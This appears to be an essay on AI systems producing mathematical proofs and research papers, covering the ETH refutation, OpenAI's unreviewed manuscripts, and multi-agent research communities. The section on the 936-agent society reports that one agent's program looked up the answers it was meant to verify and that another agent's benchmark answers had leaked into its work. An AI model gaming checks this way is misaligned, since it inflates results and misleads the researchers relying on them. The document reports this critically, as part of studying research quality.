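The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more important assumption, was disproved three weeks after the 3SUM paper. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

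Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved this false. The AI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, and the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so again the result won't make anyone's software faster. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterward.

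Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were simpler and clearer but gave somewhat slower algorithms. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a consequence for a different question, how well an ordinary computer can simulate one that guesses correctly. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study the proof with Ryan Williams. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave an even simpler refutation.

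Researchers had used the hypothesis and its stronger version to argue that many problems have no fast algorithm, and the refutation also removed the basis for those arguments. For example, Majdoddin's paper sorts a family of problems into those with fast algorithms and those that are hard, but the hardness results depend on an assumption that people believed mainly because of the stronger hypothesis. The fast algorithms still work because they don't depend on these conjectures.

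### More proofs than readers

The results that attracted the most readers were the 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on October 6. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Fortnow also noted that the model had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that the field would need a while to process the results.

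Nobody had fully verified the proofs when Fortnow wrote this, the day after the release. Some manuscripts came with a Lean version, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. People have to check the arguments in the other manuscripts themselves.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 722 results anyone has read and understood. Experts have read some of them. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that by October 30 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, had a talk about its proof. But when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, Aaronson (2026) wrote, "Even as we struggle to digest the previous courses, the endless buffet continues!" Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed up to five weeks to turn one algorithm into a readable paper. If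 each of the 372 problems took a pair of experts one month, one pair would need 31 years to get through them all.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, some papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Some of this work was done with GPT-5.6 Sol and most with newer models. In September, the researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. They had found no major error in the part they had checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest unless that part was typical.

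They argue that scientific publishing assumes authors read every result before reviewers do. When someone can produce more than they can read, that first reading doesn't happen. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Can a correct solution leave a field no wiser?

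According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Terence Tao has argued that the slow part of mathematics is now verifying arguments, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them, rather than finding them. More than two dozen Fields medalists made a stronger objection on September 11, when they signed the Declaration on Math and AI. It calls AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

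Mathematicians value open problems partly for what people learn while solving them. If a machine supplies the answer, they may get the theorem without the methods or the trained people. William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) describes how this happened to one field without any AI. As a young mathematician, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but others left the subject because the papers were hard to learn from and people thought the field was finished. Thurston later put much more effort into explaining the background of new results, and other people built on them.

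A proof can also be checked line by line without being understood. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying every step of the proof of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. When Fortnow's advisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition, Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow came to understand the lemma years later, when writing a different proof with Sophie Laplante.

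Fortnow uses the story partly to defend the AI papers, since people were complaining that OpenAI's were badly written. Early human proofs are often messy too, and better ones follow. Irit Dinur's simpler proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs, came more than a decade after the original. Readers who get stuck can now also ask an AI for help.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also worry about rushed announcements, but they don't think the harm comes from aiming AI at famous problems. They argue that anyone with access to the models can do this, so research institutions will have to adapt whether or not the companies stop. This argument shows that the change would be hard to prevent, but not that it does no damage.

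The 3SUM papers answer the objection better. In six weeks, an AI's proof became shorter and no longer depended on matrix multiplication, and people learned something new about k-SUM. The objection is still plausible for less famous problems, where a correct proof may go unread and the people who might have worked on the question have moved on.

### Why a proof travels further than a benchmark gain

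A proof contains the evidence for its claim. The theorem about 3SUM covers every list of whole numbers up to a stated size. As with any exact check, earlier failed attempts and careless reasoning don't weaken the result. An agent that reports a lower loss, by contrast, has measured some training runs on some data, and any claim beyond those runs is an inference.

A reader of a proof can also see where each assumption is used. The proof in the first 3SUM paper works only when the number of clubs is below about N^0.12, which is five clubs for a million people. A reader can find the step that requires this limit and try to get around it, as Majdoddin did to raise the limit to N^0.172. Finding the corresponding limit for a training trick takes many experiments, and the limit may still change with the next model.

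A proof can show that a statement is true without making it easy to understand. The unexplained Lean solution to 3SUM was as certain as Chan and colleagues' paper but much less useful to a human reader. Someone also has to check that the Lean statement matches the one people care about. These problems are smaller than an uncertain benchmark gain, but they take scarce human attention.

Some AI results outside mathematics are closer to a proof than to a score. For example, an engineer can check why the redesigned circuit in FrontierCS 2 is faster. Most improvements to trained models don't come with a reason that people can check, so people learn whether they transfer by trying them.

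### A society of 936 agents

The shortage of human readers may matter less if other agents can use an agent's results. The largest test so far ran for twelve weeks and ended with a preprint in November by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People chose the topics and paid for the hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about open language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

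The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to their source files. Auditing agents recomputed headline results from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in all. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were not strongly biased toward reporting success.

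A ledger catches invented numbers, but it can't show that the code did what the paper describes. When the referees at the agents' own journal were offline for lack of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own work, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

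Referees who read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and even the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Many of the published conclusions therefore failed a test that another agent thought of and ran.

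#### Rigorous but not very new

The researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 of the studies against 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, with the authors' names removed.

| | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

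Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) overgeneralized when it summarized the study as showing that agents do more rigorous research than people. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judging is also suspect because the judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judging setups that the researchers tried in a separate check failed a simple test with scrambled words.

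A second comparison looked at specific contributions instead of a general rating of quality. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers on it from leading conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. Among the human papers, 76% included a fix that beat the strongest baseline, as did 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test setup they had built themselves and stopped there.

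These gaps overstate the difference, because the human papers were selected by conferences that favor new methods. Human authors also have a reason to present a tuned version of an old method as a new one. But when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The agents didn't build much on one another's work either. Their chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Shared records of written lessons similarly narrowed the search, though they also sped up progress. Twelve weeks is a short time for a research community, but people needed only six to get from the first 3SUM paper to k-SUM.

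### Agents that stay with a question

A smaller community of agents did better at building on earlier work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, in which six agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do experiments and publish papers in a shared archive, with no score to raise. Agents retire after a while, and their successors can inherit their private notes.

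The researchers took questions from three prominent machine learning papers and hid the answers. One question was whether an AI that plays a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans. They broke each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings, and Station's reports contained 62.7% of them on average. Other research agents given similar time for experiments found between 14% and 21%. When the results came out in October, this was unusually good for questions without a metric.

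Two rules seem to have helped. A supervising agent makes the others commit to a research direction for a set period, and every agent must regularly stop and ask whether a human expert would care about its work. Without these rules, the share of findings on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The biggest loss was in experiments that change the AI's internal plans to see whether its behavior changes too. These experiments depend on earlier results, because an agent can't change the plans until someone has located them. Both rules were removed together, in only three runs, so it's unclear which one mattered.

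Station also did best on the puzzle question. Chung co-authored the original paper on it, which may have helped in framing the question and setting up the experiment. On a question about how networks remember sequences, where the agents had to train their own models, they found 41.9%. They drifted toward improving the networks' memory, where they had a score to raise, and neglected explaining how the networks forget.

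One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that the paper had not covered. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for pursuing details that would teach people little about planning.

Station's agents also worked on subjects where no answer was hidden. One was subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model picks up that model's preference, such as for cats. The agents found that the preference transfers best at a moderate rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the student's weights can change. They then found that when transfer failed at high rank, they could restore it by training only the early layers. Human researchers had independently reported the first result, but the second appears to be new.

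Independent discovery is good evidence that a result is real, but both groups may have missed the same explanation. Du and Chung cite Lawrence Feng's post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026). If Feng is right, part of the first result reflects settings that didn't suit the higher ranks. Rerunning each rank with its own best learning rate would help test this explanation.

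### Uptake without quality, and quality without uptake

Researchers follow up on answers to famous questions whether or not the answers are good. In July 2023, a Korean team claimed that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to make it within days, and within weeks they had concluded that it did not. Part of the response to the 3SUM result also came from the problem's fame and from Anthropic's decision to bring in two leading experts before the announcement.

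People can also build on a result without checking it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the first two papers by other researchers took the construction as given and studied what it depends on. Those papers show that the construction is interesting, but the evidence for its correctness comes from the Lean proof and from mathematicians who read it.

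AI also makes follow-up work easier. A swarm of agents can now look for a simpler proof or a better exponent in a few days, so the number of follow-ups is weaker evidence than it once was that experts found a result worth their time. A new exponent might also come from more tuning of the same construction. Chan and colleagues' result on k-SUM is stronger evidence of reusable insight because the idea had to work where the first algorithm did not.

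A lack of uptake is even harder to interpret, because good ideas can go unnoticed. One of the cleverest ideas in FrontierCS 2, which shrank private database lookups, was overlooked until researchers read the patches. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may contain others like it. To measure quality separately from fame, someone could pick 30 of those manuscripts at random, give each to a pair of specialists for a month, and count how many led to a simpler proof or a new result.
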